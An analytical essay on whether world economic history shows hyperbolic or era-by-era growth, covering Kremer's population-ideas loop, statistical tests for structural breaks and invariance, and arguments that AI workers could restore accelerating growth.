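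Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gives a fuller account in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and the discussion below it. He suggests human evolution may have supported most growth in the foraging era. Foragers also moved too often to accumulate capital as farmers did. Farming societies grew by converting land to fields, spreading and breeding crops and animals, acquiring draft animals and gradually improving their methods through practice.

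Garfinkel lists seven ways in which industrial societies differ from earlier ones. They burn fossil fuels, whereas people used to get most of their energy from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them. They also organise scientific research, which previously contributed almost nothing to growth. The other five differences are agriculture's smaller share of the economy, faster transport and communication, a freer and better-educated population, modern financial and legal institutions, and a belief that progress is possible.

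China grew without most of these between about AD 200 and 1800. As Garfinkel remembers one economic history of the country, much of its growth came from new crops, first early-ripening rice and later American plants. People also drained marshes, terraced hills and traded in larger markets, while better machines mattered much less.

This account casts doubt on Kremer's mechanism, in which growth was faster in 1950 than in 10,000 BC mainly because more people were having ideas. Garfinkel tests the theory with an extreme case that he admits is unfair. If the world of 10,000 BC had held as many foragers as there are people today, and if early ideas were slightly easier to find, Kremer's theory implies that those foragers would soon have been innovating faster than modern societies do.

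Roodman replies that economists use "technology" for anything that raises output from given inputs, including institutions and culture. A larger population can also try out more of those. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate as inventions do, and attributes them to deeper structural forces. Roodman's broad definition keeps Kremer's equation applicable to every era but makes a single exponent harder to defend. If technology means rice varieties in one era and laboratories in another, there is no obvious reason for it to respond to population by the same rule in both.

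Even in Kremer's own framework, the acceleration depends on parameters that may differ between eras. Garfinkel reports that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters comes from more recent data. In Kremer's general formula, for example, if ψ is 1 and land's share of output is a third, B falls to zero when φ reaches −2. Each doubling of technology then cuts the percentage improvement from a given number of inventors to an eighth, and growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic.

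Modern countries provide another reason to doubt that population size explains everything. South Korea's growth rate may have been ten times North Korea's for much of their history, a gap that population cannot explain. Garfinkel argues that if bad institutions can hold one country back so far, some obstacle could have held back every country before the industrial era. He also points out that industrialisation began in Britain, while China made little technical progress despite having comparable technology and perhaps thirty times as many people. This second point is weaker against Kremer, because his equation describes the world as a whole and does not predict where growth will start.

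### Growth within an era need not be exponential

Garfinkel regards Hanson's three exponentials as the neatest alternative to the hyperbola, but not the most likely. In another common account, growth slows within each era until a breakthrough restarts it, so each era follows an S-curve. Garfinkel leans towards a messier account, in which growth may have followed no simple formula within each era, but the era's conditions roughly limited how fast it could go. For instance, climate and evolution could have pushed forager populations up and down for hundreds of thousands of years without their ever growing as fast as farming populations did.

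These possibilities matter most for forecasts that start from the present. If the industrial era is exponential, growth should continue at about the current rate until something replaces industry. If it is an S-curve, growth should slow as the easy innovations run out. A ceiling supports an even less specific forecast, because an industrial economy could grow at any rate up to the limit.

Christiano objects that a theory of this kind loses content as its supporters add unknowns. Once nobody can predict what a revolution will look like or when it will come, the theory amounts to the observation that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again. Garfinkel largely accepts this but thinks such ignorance may be justified. His regression on population before 1700 could not distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth, and he doesn't trust the data enough to rely on the result.

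### Why the causes would change together

A long list of differences between eras can weaken the case for a break. Suppose seven changes occur at different times over several thousand years, and each raises the growth rate by a seventh of the total increase. In sparse and noisy data, those seven small steps would be hard to tell apart from a smooth acceleration.

Christiano therefore wants a reason why Garfinkel's seven differences should all have appeared at once. He can see one for the start of farming. A society's food is what it finds plus what it grows. If the amount it finds stays roughly constant while the amount it grows keeps increasing, total growth speeds up once grown food becomes a large share of the total. He sees no comparable reason for industry, and the number of competing explanations makes him suspicious.

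Garfinkel replies that people can know that things changed together without knowing why. The differences on his list seem to have appeared within the same few centuries, and he takes this to be the common view. He also doesn't think they were independent, because historians usually describe something like a chain reaction.

He gives the economic historian Robert Allen's account as an example. Expanding trade networks set off a boom in England, especially in textiles, and the boom made English wages unusually high. High wages made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. England also had abundant cheap coal, which people were already burning in place of wood, so coal-powered machines were cheap to run. Jobs in trade and manufacturing encouraged people to learn to read and calculate. Together these conditions supported the steam technology and organised research of the nineteenth century.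 Growth that had begun with trade could then continue through innovation, and it spread to other countries.

In this story, several items on Garfinkel's list change because others changed first, which is the kind of reason Christiano asked for. The timing is a problem, though. Garfinkel agrees that coal didn't matter much until the nineteenth century, but world growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800, helped by wider trade and by American crops such as potatoes and maize. By one set of estimates, British output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, doubling roughly every 115 years, which is about eight times as fast as Hanson's farming mode. Christiano replies to Allen's account that if earlier conditions had already produced a great acceleration, that acceleration is mostly what he wants to forecast.

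Part of this disagreement is about timescale. Three or four centuries are less than half of one doubling time in the farming era, so on a chart of ten thousand years Allen's chain of events looks like a sudden break. To someone living in 1650 it would have looked like gradual acceleration, and a forecaster who extended the acceleration would have done better than one who assumed the farming rate would last. World totals also mix societies at different stages, so they would change slowly even if every society changed abruptly. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* notes that foragers occupied large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia, and all of Australia, until quite recently.

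The case for a break is therefore uneven. The change from foraging to farming has a clear mechanism that even Christiano finds plausible, but hardly any reliable numbers. The industrial change has far better numbers, but they show a transition that took centuries, and historians still disagree about its cause.

### One theory with more than one regime

Growth theorists offer a more formal explanation of why the causes would change together. They write a single set of equations whose solution behaves one way for a long time and then another way. In *Unified Growth Theory and Comparative Development*, Galor (2010) describes the facts such a theory has to reproduce: living standards stagnated for thousands of years, and then income per person rose tenfold in two centuries.

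In Galor's model with the economist David Weil, parents choose how many children to have and how much to educate each one. The result depends on two relations. Technology improves faster when the population is larger or better educated, and education is more valuable when technology is changing quickly, because educated people cope better with new methods.

At first the population is small and technology barely changes, so parents don't pay for education. Population and technology slowly raise each other, much as in Kremer's model, and this can go on for millennia with little effect on income. Eventually technology changes fast enough for education to be worth its cost. Educated children speed up progress, which makes education more valuable to the next generation, and the equilibrium without education disappears. Families have more children at first because they can afford them, then fewer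 as they spend more on each child. Education, innovation and family size all change in the same period because each depends on the others.

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott use a simpler mechanism in *Malthus to Solow*. Their economy has two ways of producing the same good. The traditional technology needs land as well as labour and capital, and the modern one needs only labour and capital. Both improve at constant rates throughout history, but for a long time the modern one is too poor to be worth using. If A is the productivity of the modern technology, r the cost of renting capital, w the wage and θ the share of output that goes to capital, firms start using it when:

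A > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

The right-hand side is the cost of producing one unit if A were 1. Under Malthusian conditions wages stay constant, so the right-hand side hardly changes. A keeps growing and must eventually exceed it. Workers and capital then shift to the modern technology, land no longer limits production, and income per person starts to rise. The economy enters a new growth regime even though no parameter has changed.

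Nielsen complains that growth theorists cut a straight line into pieces and give each piece its own mechanism, but models like these use one set of equations for all of history. Roodman's objection is better. He says he has seen no compact set of equations whose solutions give repeated bursts of growth, and both of these models produce only the one transition their inventors set out to explain. Day and Walter come closer to answering him in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*. Population, technology and social infrastructure interact in their model, which can switch between several phases or collapse, and they work out the probabilities of different sequences. But because the model can generate many different histories, it gains little support from matching the one that happened.

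The two single-transition models also differ on whether population size affects innovation. A larger population speeds it up in Galor and Weil's model but makes no difference in Hansen and Prescott's, where growth settles at a constant rate once the modern technology has taken over. The second model therefore gives no reason to expect another acceleration unless a third technology appears.

Past output would not reveal such a technology. Before the switch, nobody in Hansen and Prescott's economy uses the modern technology, so its steady improvement does not affect production. A forecaster with perfect records of the farming era could estimate how fast traditional methods were improving, but not how fast the economy would grow after the switch.

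## The case for pooling only what rests on a lasting cause

The forecaster in Hansen and Prescott's economy would be wrong about growth after the switch, but everything the farming records had shown about traditional methods would still be true. Those methods keep improving at the old rate while fewer people use them. Because total growth can change while the relations that produce it stay the same, the third position on growth curves is to pool a causal relation across eras if it stayed the same, using each era's own values for its inputs.

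In Kremer's loop, more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. Under this rule, a forecaster checks each of these three links separately, because one can fail while the other two still hold.

### Relations that survive a change elsewhere

In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo called an equation autonomous if it keeps holding when something changes the other equations in the same system. In his example, a driver on a flat, dry road can work out very accurately how a car's speed depends on pressure on the accelerator, but that relation may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The relation between the fuel burned and the heat it releases would still hold. A close fit is no evidence of autonomy, since the accelerator curve may fit better than any relation an engineer could measure inside the engine.

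In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect such failures in economics, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. People act on what they expect, so a relation that held under one policy can disappear under another. For example, unemployment in the decades after the Second World War tended to be low when inflation was high. This pattern depended partly on surprise, because firms hired more workers when prices rose before wages did. If a government kept inflation high permanently to reduce unemployment, workers would come to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages in advance, and the extra hiring would stop.

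The old relation between income and births could fail in the same way, because it was the combined result of parents' decisions. In Galor and Weil's model, parents have fewer children once education becomes worthwhile.

### Testing whether a relation stays the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned invariance into a statistical test. The test needs a target, Y, some candidate causes, X, and data from several environments. An environment is a group of observations made under the same conditions, and the inputs may behave quite differently from one environment to the next. For any set of candidate causes, the hypothesis is that in every environment:

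Y = μ + γ × X + ε

The constant μ and the coefficients γ must be the same everywhere. The errors ε must follow the same distribution everywhere and be independent of the causes in the set.

To test a set, a researcher fits the equation to all the environments except one and predicts Y in the one left out. If the errors are larger than chance would explain, the set fails. This is a version of a test the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The researcher repeats it for every possible set, including the empty one, leaving out each environment in turn, and reports only the variables that appear in every surviving set. If the true causes satisfy the hypothesis, a researcher testing at the 5% level has at least a 95% chance of reporting no false causes. In simulations by Peters and colleagues, their method stayed within that error rate, while every rival method they tried had error rates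 of 40% or more in some settings.

They also applied the method to yeast, using 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that were each missing one gene. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied much more in the altered strains, so the empty set of predictors failed. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, YMR321C behaved in about the same way in both groups. A researcher could therefore pool the groups to estimate the relation between the two genes, even though the activity of YMR321C alone differed between them.

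A rejection means the set of causes being tested doesn't give the same relation in every environment. Either the set leaves out a cause or includes a wrong one, or something has changed how the target itself responds, and the test doesn't show which. Passing is weaker evidence, because the environments may have been too similar to reveal a difference. With only one environment, even the empty set passes, so the method identifies no causes.

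Once a set has passed the test, Peters and colleagues estimate its coefficients from all the environments together, even though the inputs differ between environments. This procedure is a statistical version of the third position. They warn that merging environments before the test provides more data but removes contrasts that could have exposed a false cause.

### What a single world series can support

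World history isn't divided into labelled environments, but Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, adapted the test to a single series in which nobody knows when conditions changed. Their version looks for a relation that holds at every date while the inputs shift. If something acts directly on the target, they expect every set of candidate causes to fail the test, so the method would return no causes rather than wrong ones.

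The inputs to growth have shifted, since world population rose from about four million in 10,000 BC to over five billion in 1990. But the method assumes that the target doesn't affect its own causes, and growth is a feedback loop between people and ideas. Frequent observations could help, because last year's population can't depend on this year's inventions. However, Kremer has 37 observations of world population, and those between 5000 BC and 1000 BC are a thousand years apart. In that time, people and ideas could have influenced each other many times.

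Choosing the environments is also difficult, because a researcher may divide the data only by something that the target doesn't affect, such as the calendar. Dividing history into the years before and after industrialisation breaks this rule, because industrialisation was partly a result of new technology. Picking a date because growth jumped then also breaks it.

Finally, nobody has measured world technology over ten thousand years. Kremer infers it from population, and he notes that the growth record alone can't separate ψ, the effect of more inventors, from φ, the effect of existing technology. A researcher can therefore use a world series to show that the loop as a whole changed, but not which link changed or whether any one link stayed the same. To learn that, the researcher needs to compare places that differed for some outside reason.

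### Five regions that the sea cut off

Kremer found such places in regions that were separated at the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Human inventions did not cause the flooding, so these regions come much closer to proper environments than historical eras do.

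If all five began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have had more ideas. By 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the larger ones should have had better technology and more people per square kilometre. The table compares Kremer's estimates of density with those from his simple equation, which he set to match the Old World.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's equation |
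|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. According to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, the Tasmanians' 10,000 years alone are the longest isolation known in human history. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and all five, including Flinders Island, one time in 120.

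In this comparison, unlike in the world series, historians can observe tools and farming directly rather than infer them from population. The comparison therefore supports the link from people to ideas as well as the link from ideas to people. Britain is a smaller example. It fell behind after the sea separated it from the Continent around 5500 BC, and immigrants later brought in farming and metalworking.

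Kremer's equation fits the order of the population densities much better than their sizes. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. To match the Old World, population growth must rise by 3.35 percentage points for every extra billion people, more than six times what Kremer found in the world series. With that value, the Old World's population becomes infinite in about 1573, so the match depends on ending the calculation shortly before then. Under different assumptions about the starting population and contact across the Sahara, the figure for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

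Tasmanians also lost the ability to make bone tools, which the basic equation can't explain because it only allows technology to improve. Kremer suggests that very small populations may forget faster than they invent.

Five regions are also too few to rule out other advantages of size, such as more climates and more species to domesticate. Tom Davidson, who drew on Kremer's comparison in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists as an open question whether population explains the ranking. The evidence is good enough to take the link from people to ideas seriously, but not to determine how strong it is.

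### The link from output to people

For most of history, population was what economists call an accumulable input, meaning that more output led to more of it. Davidson dates the end of this link in developed countries to about 1880. After that, extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Kremer mentions several possible reasons, including that when wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, and that women's earnings rose relative to men's.

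This break is easier to recognise from its cause than from the growth record. In Kremer's preferred regression, a Chow test gave little evidence of a break in 1970. He still thought the slowdown differed from earlier ones, because incomes had risen and no great war or epidemic explained it. Demographers count births separately from output, so they can see that the link changed. This makes it harder for a supporter of the loop to declare a link broken just because a forecast failed.

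The loss of this link can stop growth from accelerating even if researchers produce ideas just as before. In Kremer's general research equation, the yearly addition to technology is g × p^ψ × A^φ. Dividing by A gives:

growth rate of A = g × p^ψ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose φ is below 1 and the number of researchers, p, grows at a constant rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at ψ × n, and the bottom grows at 1−φ times the growth rate of A. Technology can grow steadily only if these are equal, so:

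steady growth rate of A = ψ × n / (1−φ)

While more output led to more people, n kept rising and technology accelerated. When births stopped responding to output, the same equation gave steady growth. If n falls to zero, technological growth gradually stops, even if researchers work the same way as before.

At Lucas's suggestion, Kremer worked out which values of ψ and φ would let one research equation cover both eras. He assumed a scale exponent of 1 before the transition, and annual growth of 2% in technology and 1% in population in the modern period. Setting ψ to 6/5 and φ to 2/5 satisfies both conditions. This shows that the same equation can produce hyperbolic growth in one era and exponential growth in the next, but it doesn't test the equation, because Kremer chose the values to meet those conditions.

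It also weakens Roodman's objection that American economic growth held steady while population growth fell to a quarter of its earlier rate. The equation depends on the number of researchers, which kept growing exponentially as a larger share of people went into research. That share can't rise forever, so models of this type imply slower growth in income per person as population growth slows. Davidson gives these models about a 75% chance of being the right explanation for the recent period.

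The link from people to ideas may not have been perfectly constant either. Kremer thinks it plausible that research productivity rose around 1800, because of social changes or because a group of related inventions became possible at about the same time. If so, a forecaster can pool data from before and after 1800 to estimate the form of the relation, but not to estimate the constant g.

### Falling research productivity

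Bloom and colleagues (2020) provide the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. They estimate from about 80 years of American data that φ is –2.1, which Davidson uses throughout his report. With that value, research effort has to grow 3.1% a year to keep technology growing 1% a year.

For any φ below 1, the percentage gain from a fixed number of researchers falls as technology improves, so a fall in that gain doesn't mean that the link from researchers to ideas has failed. The relation has changed only if φ, ψ or g has changed.

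A harder check is to put the modern estimate into Kremer's formula for the farming era. If ψ is 1 and land receives a third of output, B is again close to zero, so growth wouldn't have accelerated. But Kremer also has a version in which people accumulate capital and land's share may be only a tenth. B is then about 0.69, and growth is clearly hyperbolic. So the modern research equation might have produced the ancient acceleration, depending on land's share, which nobody knows well. The modern value of –2.1 is still far from Kremer's 2/5, so if Bloom's estimate is right, at least one of Kremer's assumptions about the two eras must be wrong.

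The φ estimate of –2.1 is a pooled figure. Davidson reports values of about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, where progress has been much easier to sustain. A single φ for the whole economy may therefore be a poor description of both these fields and the rest.

Roodman replies that the conflict between falling research returns and accelerating growth is partly an illusion, because returns to all inputs together can increase while returns to research fall. That is why his illustrative economy still tended to explode. However, every input in that economy, including labour, responds to output. His answer applies to an economy in which more output leads to more people, and in ours it no longer does.

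Davidson uses the same reasoning to decide what ended the acceleration. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, despite the steep fall in research productivity, if higher output had continued to produce a larger population. The fall in births would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had not become harder to find. He concludes that the demographic transition was probably the main cause, though he allows that it might have been sharply diminishing returns instead.

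### Researchers that output can buy

If the missing link runs from output to researchers, AI could restore it. Davidson imagines AI robots that can do any job for less than a human worker costs. Firms could then spend output on more workers. He writes that "this time will be the same" in the sense that labour would again be accumulable.

A small model based on his equations shows why diminishing returns need not prevent this. Suppose AI workers, L, do nearly all the work, so that output is A × L. A fixed share of output, s, goes into making more of them. Ignoring wear and tear:

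growth rate of L = s × A

Better technology now makes the workforce grow faster, and the larger workforce improves technology. With ψ equal to 1, the growth rate of technology settles at:

growth rate of A = s × A / (2–φ)

With φ at –2.1, this is about a quarter of what it would be with φ at 1. But the growth rate is proportional to A in both cases, so growth is hyperbolic and keeps accelerating, at least until it reaches physical limits. Steep diminishing returns only slow the acceleration.

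The result depends on AI workers making goods as well as doing research. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2017) analysed an economy in which machines do all the research but humans still make everything else. More ideas raise output, but higher output can't increase the number of workers producing goods, and growth slows if φ is below zero. Davidson replies that automated researchers would probably find ways to automate production too, and that φ seems to be positive in the fields that matter most for building AI.

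Aghion and colleagues also point out that one essential task can hold back the whole economy if machines can't do it. Davidson accepts this but thinks growth could rise a great deal before the bottleneck took effect. In 2021 he estimated about a 30% chance that world growth would exceed 30% a year by 2100.

This argument relies less on the historical curve than Roodman's forecast does. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, says that if better data showed no smooth acceleration in the past, the theoretical case for AI-driven growth would survive but be somewhat weaker. That seems true of the third position generally, because historical evidence can support the links from researchers to ideas and from ideas to output, but only evidence about AI can show that more output can be turned into more researchers.

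### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus defines a singularity as computing and AI crossing some boundary after which economic growth rises rapidly. He asks what we should expect to see in economic statistics if one were approaching, and argues that the key question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs.

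The CES function that Hanson used to join growth modes shows why. If its two terms are labour and quality-adjusted capital, the weight on capital's growth rate equals capital's share of income in a competitive economy. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1–a), where a is the power in the function, measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, a is positive, so capital's weight rises as capital outgrows labour, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, a is negative, so the weight shifts to labour as capital outgrows it, and the scarcity of workers limits growth.

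In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the elasticity is 1.25, labour is constant, and technology makes capital 10% more effective each year. Economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant. Capital's share of income rises slowly as this happens, and economists could look for that rise as an early sign.

By Davidson's count, Nordhaus ran seven tests on American data, covering productivity, real wages, capital's share and the price and quantity of capital. Five suggested that the economy was not moving towards a singularity. The other two suggested that it was, but so slowly that explosive growth would not arrive until around 2100. Hanson, writing about the 2015 version, counted six predictions and said that the data contradicted four. Nordhaus repeated three tests on the information technology sector. The results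 were slightly more favourable to a singularity, but still put explosive growth more than a few decades away.

The data run only to about 2014, before modern AI systems existed, so Davidson took the results as evidence against explosive growth before 2040 but not against it later in the century. The data also can't be used to measure AI's effect on the economy since then. No one seems to have fully rerun the analysis on newer data, and later work has concentrated on theory. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, presents a model in which capital and data accumulate together and make output infinite at a finite date, though neither could do so alone. The model doesn't use Nordhaus's assumption that capital can easily replace labour, so an elasticity below 1 might not rule out a singularity.

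### Evidence that the loop holds again

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a more direct test, which measures the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. In the growth equation, this number is 1 + B, so a value above 1 means hyperbolic growth. The paper suggests estimating this number over a moving window, looking for breaks, and treating each regime separately. A claim that a singularity is coming would require a regime in which the value is above 1 and no physical limit, such as on power or memory, holds progress back.

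That would be good evidence that capability is accelerating, but not that a loop is causing it. If investors put money into AI at an ever faster rate, capability might accelerate and the measure might rise above 1, even if none of that money came from what AI produced. To show that there is a loop, a forecaster needs evidence for each link in it.

The link from output to researchers would hold only if income from AI's own work paid for a growing AI research workforce. Spending that depends on investors' hopes doesn't yet count, because it could stop without any change in output.

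If the link from researchers to ideas holds, progress should speed up when a laboratory adds AI researchers while its human staff and computing power for experiments stay the same. There is now evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but busy laboratories tend to add staff, chips and AI together, so AI's effect is hard to isolate. An outside shock would be more informative, such as a power failure or an export ban that took AI workers away from some laboratories and not others. This would separate the laboratories much as the rising seas separated Kremer's regions, and researchers could then check whether the same ψ and φ predicted the loss of progress in each one.

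The link from ideas to output should show up well beyond the AI industry, in faster productivity growth and a rising capital share. Davidson expects signs to appear first in data on machine learning, then in the information technology sector, then in variables like those Nordhaus tested, and finally in total output. Slow GWP growth in the loop's early years would therefore be weak evidence against it. If the AI workforce kept multiplying for a long time and the wider economy still didn't respond, the most likely explanation would be that machines couldn't yet do some essential task.

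## What statistical tests can and cannot tell from the historical record

A researcher who pools separate exponentials can easily mistake them for one hyperbola. In Robin Hanson's preferred model of world output, the growth rate is constant within each era, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry, so the scale exponent B is zero in all three. By his count, output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting era and 7.6 times in the farming era, and has doubled at least 9.2 times in the industrial era. A researcher who didn't know about the eras and took one observation from the middle of each would find that the growth rate rises with output, as it does on a hyperbola.

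In the growth equation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B. So B is the number of times the growth rate doubles, divided by the number of times output doubles.

| From the middle of one era to the next | Growth rate multiplies by | Doublings of the growth rate | Doublings of output | Pooled B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 246 | 7.94 | 8.25 | 0.96 |
| Farming to industry | 144 | 7.17 | 8.4 | 0.85 |

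The researcher would conclude that growth is hyperbolic, with a B of about 0.9. Under the growth equation, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. Industrial output in this model grows 11% a year, so the researcher would expect infinite output within about eleven years. But output in the industrial mode would keep doubling every 6.3 years.

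More observations would hardly help. A straight line fitted to hundreds of them, spaced evenly over the range of log output, would still give a B of about 0.8, because growth differs only between eras.

The size of the estimated B also cannot distinguish a hyperbola from a series of exponentials, because both can produce similar values. In Hanson's other model, the sum of four exponentials, comparing the middle of farming with the middle of industry gives a B of 0.58. Roodman's estimate from real data since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, and AI Impacts gets between 0.5 and 0.75 from DeLong's output series.

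The two explanations imply different growth patterns within each era. If B was 0.55 throughout, the growth rate should have risen about eighteenfold over the farming era's 7.6 doublings. If farming was a separate exponential, the growth rate should have stayed constant until industry arrived.

### Testing for a break

Chow's test, which Kremer applied to 1970, is for a structural break at a date the researcher knows in advance. The researcher fits the equation once to all the data, then separately to the data before and after that date. Two fits always leave smaller errors than one, so the test asks whether the errors shrink by more than chance would explain. Let SSE₁ be the sum of squared errors from the single fit, SSE₂ the sum from the two separate fits, k the number of parameters in the equation and n the number of observations. Then:

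F = [(SSE₁ − SSE₂) / k] / [SSE₂ / (n − 2k)]

A large F is evidence of a break. With one parameter and plenty of data, F exceeds about 3.8 only 5% of the time if there was no break.

That threshold is valid only if the date came from outside the data. Suppose a researcher tries many dates and keeps the one with the largest F. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real rate is lower, but still well above 5%. Picking the date from a graph has the same effect, because the researcher has searched by eye. Picking 1800 because historians call it the start of the Industrial Revolution also has this effect if they chose that date because growth jumped then.

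In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how large the biggest test statistic tends to be when a researcher searches for a break and there is none. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) gives corrected thresholds. If one parameter can change, the 5% threshold is 3.79 for a single date in the middle of the sample and 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of it. If two parameters can change, such as s and B, the thresholds are 5.97 and 11.72. A result that is significant for a date fixed in advance may therefore not be significant for a date found by searching.

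Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for data with several breaks. The econometrician Bruce Hansen describes two approaches in *Structural Breaks* (2012). A researcher can search for the combination of dates that leaves the smallest errors overall, or find one break, divide the data there and test each part again. The second approach works because, in a long series with two breaks, the best single break date tends to fall on one of them.

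The estimated date of a break can be very uncertain even in good data. Bruce Hansen used about two hundred quarterly observations to look for a break in his equation for forecasting American GDP. The best estimate was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval three years wide, while another, designed to stay reliable when breaks are small, gave one thirty years wide.

### When something else looks like a break

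Break tests compare a relation that never changes with one that changes suddenly, so they may find a break even when the relation changes smoothly. For example, in a perfect hyperbola with a B of 0.55, growth becomes about 1.5 times as fast with every doubling of output. A researcher who tests it for constant growth will find a break. Testing each part again will reveal more breaks, and the history will seem to consist of several eras, each faster than the last, although one rule produced all of it.

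The remedy is to test for a change in s or B in the hyperbolic equation instead of a change in the growth rate. Robin Hanson's 58-year mode shows how easily a gradual transition can be fitted as an extra era, since it seems to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

A run of good luck can also look like the start of a faster trend if its effects last. In some series, shocks fade and the series returns to its trend. In others, every shock is permanent, a property econometricians call a unit root. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) counts tests that distinguish unit roots from broken trends among the field's three main advances in the previous fifteen years. The distinction matters here because shocks also carry forward in Roodman's model.

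### Why the long record strains these tests

Searches for a break usually leave out the first and last 15% of the sample, because a fit to a handful of observations is unreliable. Roodman's preferred series has 35 intervals between observations, so the rule requires at least five on each side of a break. A researcher could therefore test only dates from 1000 BCE to 1970. The change from foraging to farming, the clearest case for separate regimes, falls outside that range. The recent slowdown, the period that matters most for a forecast, is near the end of that range, where Bruce Hansen warns that the tests are weak.

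Andrews's thresholds also assume that the explanatory variable behaves the same way throughout the sample. In the growth equation, that variable is output, which rises about 46,000-fold in Roodman's series. That rise might produce a large test statistic even if the relation between output and growth stayed the same.

Small samples make a false finding of a break more likely. In Bruce Hansen's American example, the largest statistic was 27, for which the standard tables give a p-value of 0.008. He then used a bootstrap, which generates many artificial datasets from the actual explanatory variables but with no break in the relation. More than 10% of them produced a statistic at least as large, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

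The bootstrap also works when an explanatory variable's behaviour changes, which makes it attractive for economic history. But the version Hansen recommends requires errors that are uncorrelated over time, and the errors in Roodman's model are correlated. To test the long record for breaks, a researcher would have to simulate the whole growth process, including shocks, and the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

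### What extra parameters cost

Another approach is to compare whole models, with a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges a fixed price for each parameter:

BIC = n × ln(SSE / n) + k × ln(n)

Here k is the total number of parameters in the model. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with each parameter. The preferred model is the one with the lowest total. With 54 observations, as in Robin Hanson's data, each parameter adds about 4 points to the total.

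Hanson's published errors allow a rough comparison. His sum of four exponentials has eight parameters and an average error of 1.8%, while a hyperbola with three parameters has an average error of 10%. The sum of exponentials gains about 185 points for its better fit and loses 20 as a penalty for its five extra parameters, so it scores far better than the hyperbola.

This calculation treats the 54 errors as independent evidence, but they come in waves that last for centuries. If they carried only as much information as ten independent errors, the lead would shrink from 165 points to about 23. That lead would still be clear, but it is over a hyperbola that was easy to reject, so it provides little evidence about a model like Roodman's.

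The criterion separates Hanson's own two models much less clearly. Both have eight parameters, and the one he prefers, which joins three exponentials gradually, has a total squared error 8.5% smaller. That is a difference of about 5 points if the errors are independent, and about 1 point if there are effectively only ten independent errors. Although the two models fit the past about equally well, they give very different forecasts, with industrial output doubling every 15 years in one and every 6.3 years in the other.

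### Roodman's checks on his own model

Roodman tested his model by checking where each actual figure fell in the range of outcomes the model predicted from the previous figure. If 30% of the predicted outcomes were lower than the actual one, for example, that observation's quantile is 0.3. If the model is right, the quantiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each should be unrelated to the next.

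The preferred fit passes the test for an even spread, with a p-value of 0.489. Roodman suggests it may pass only because the sample is small, since the fits that use yearly data after 1950 fail it. The preferred fit clearly fails the test for independence, with a p-value of 0.007. The quantiles rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall with every observation from 1960. World output exceeded the model's predictions in the first century of industrialisation and has fallen further below them in recent decades.

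Those quantiles come from parameters that Roodman estimated on the whole series, including the Industrial Revolution. He therefore also ran an out-of-sample test, in which he refitted the model for each observation using only the earlier ones and then scored its prediction. The earliest fits often failed for lack of data, and the results became stable only around 1500. After that, the same pattern appeared, more strongly.

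Growth at the start of industrialisation is only fairly mildly surprising under Roodman's model. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the actual figure for 1820. Robin Hanson's constant growth rate for the farming era fits much worse. At that rate, output would have risen from $397 billion in 1700 to about $435 billion in 1820, but Roodman's series puts it at $741 billion. Since 1960, however, growth has not accelerated as Roodman's hyperbolic curve would.

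Roodman also reports that a statistical test overwhelmingly rejects exponential growth, but he tested only a single exponential for the entire series. The test would also reject a single exponential if the series consisted of three separate ones, as the example at the start of this section shows. Similarly, his standard error of 0.05 for B measures the uncertainty about B if one process produced the whole series, and is not evidence that one did.

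### Did growth accelerate before industry?

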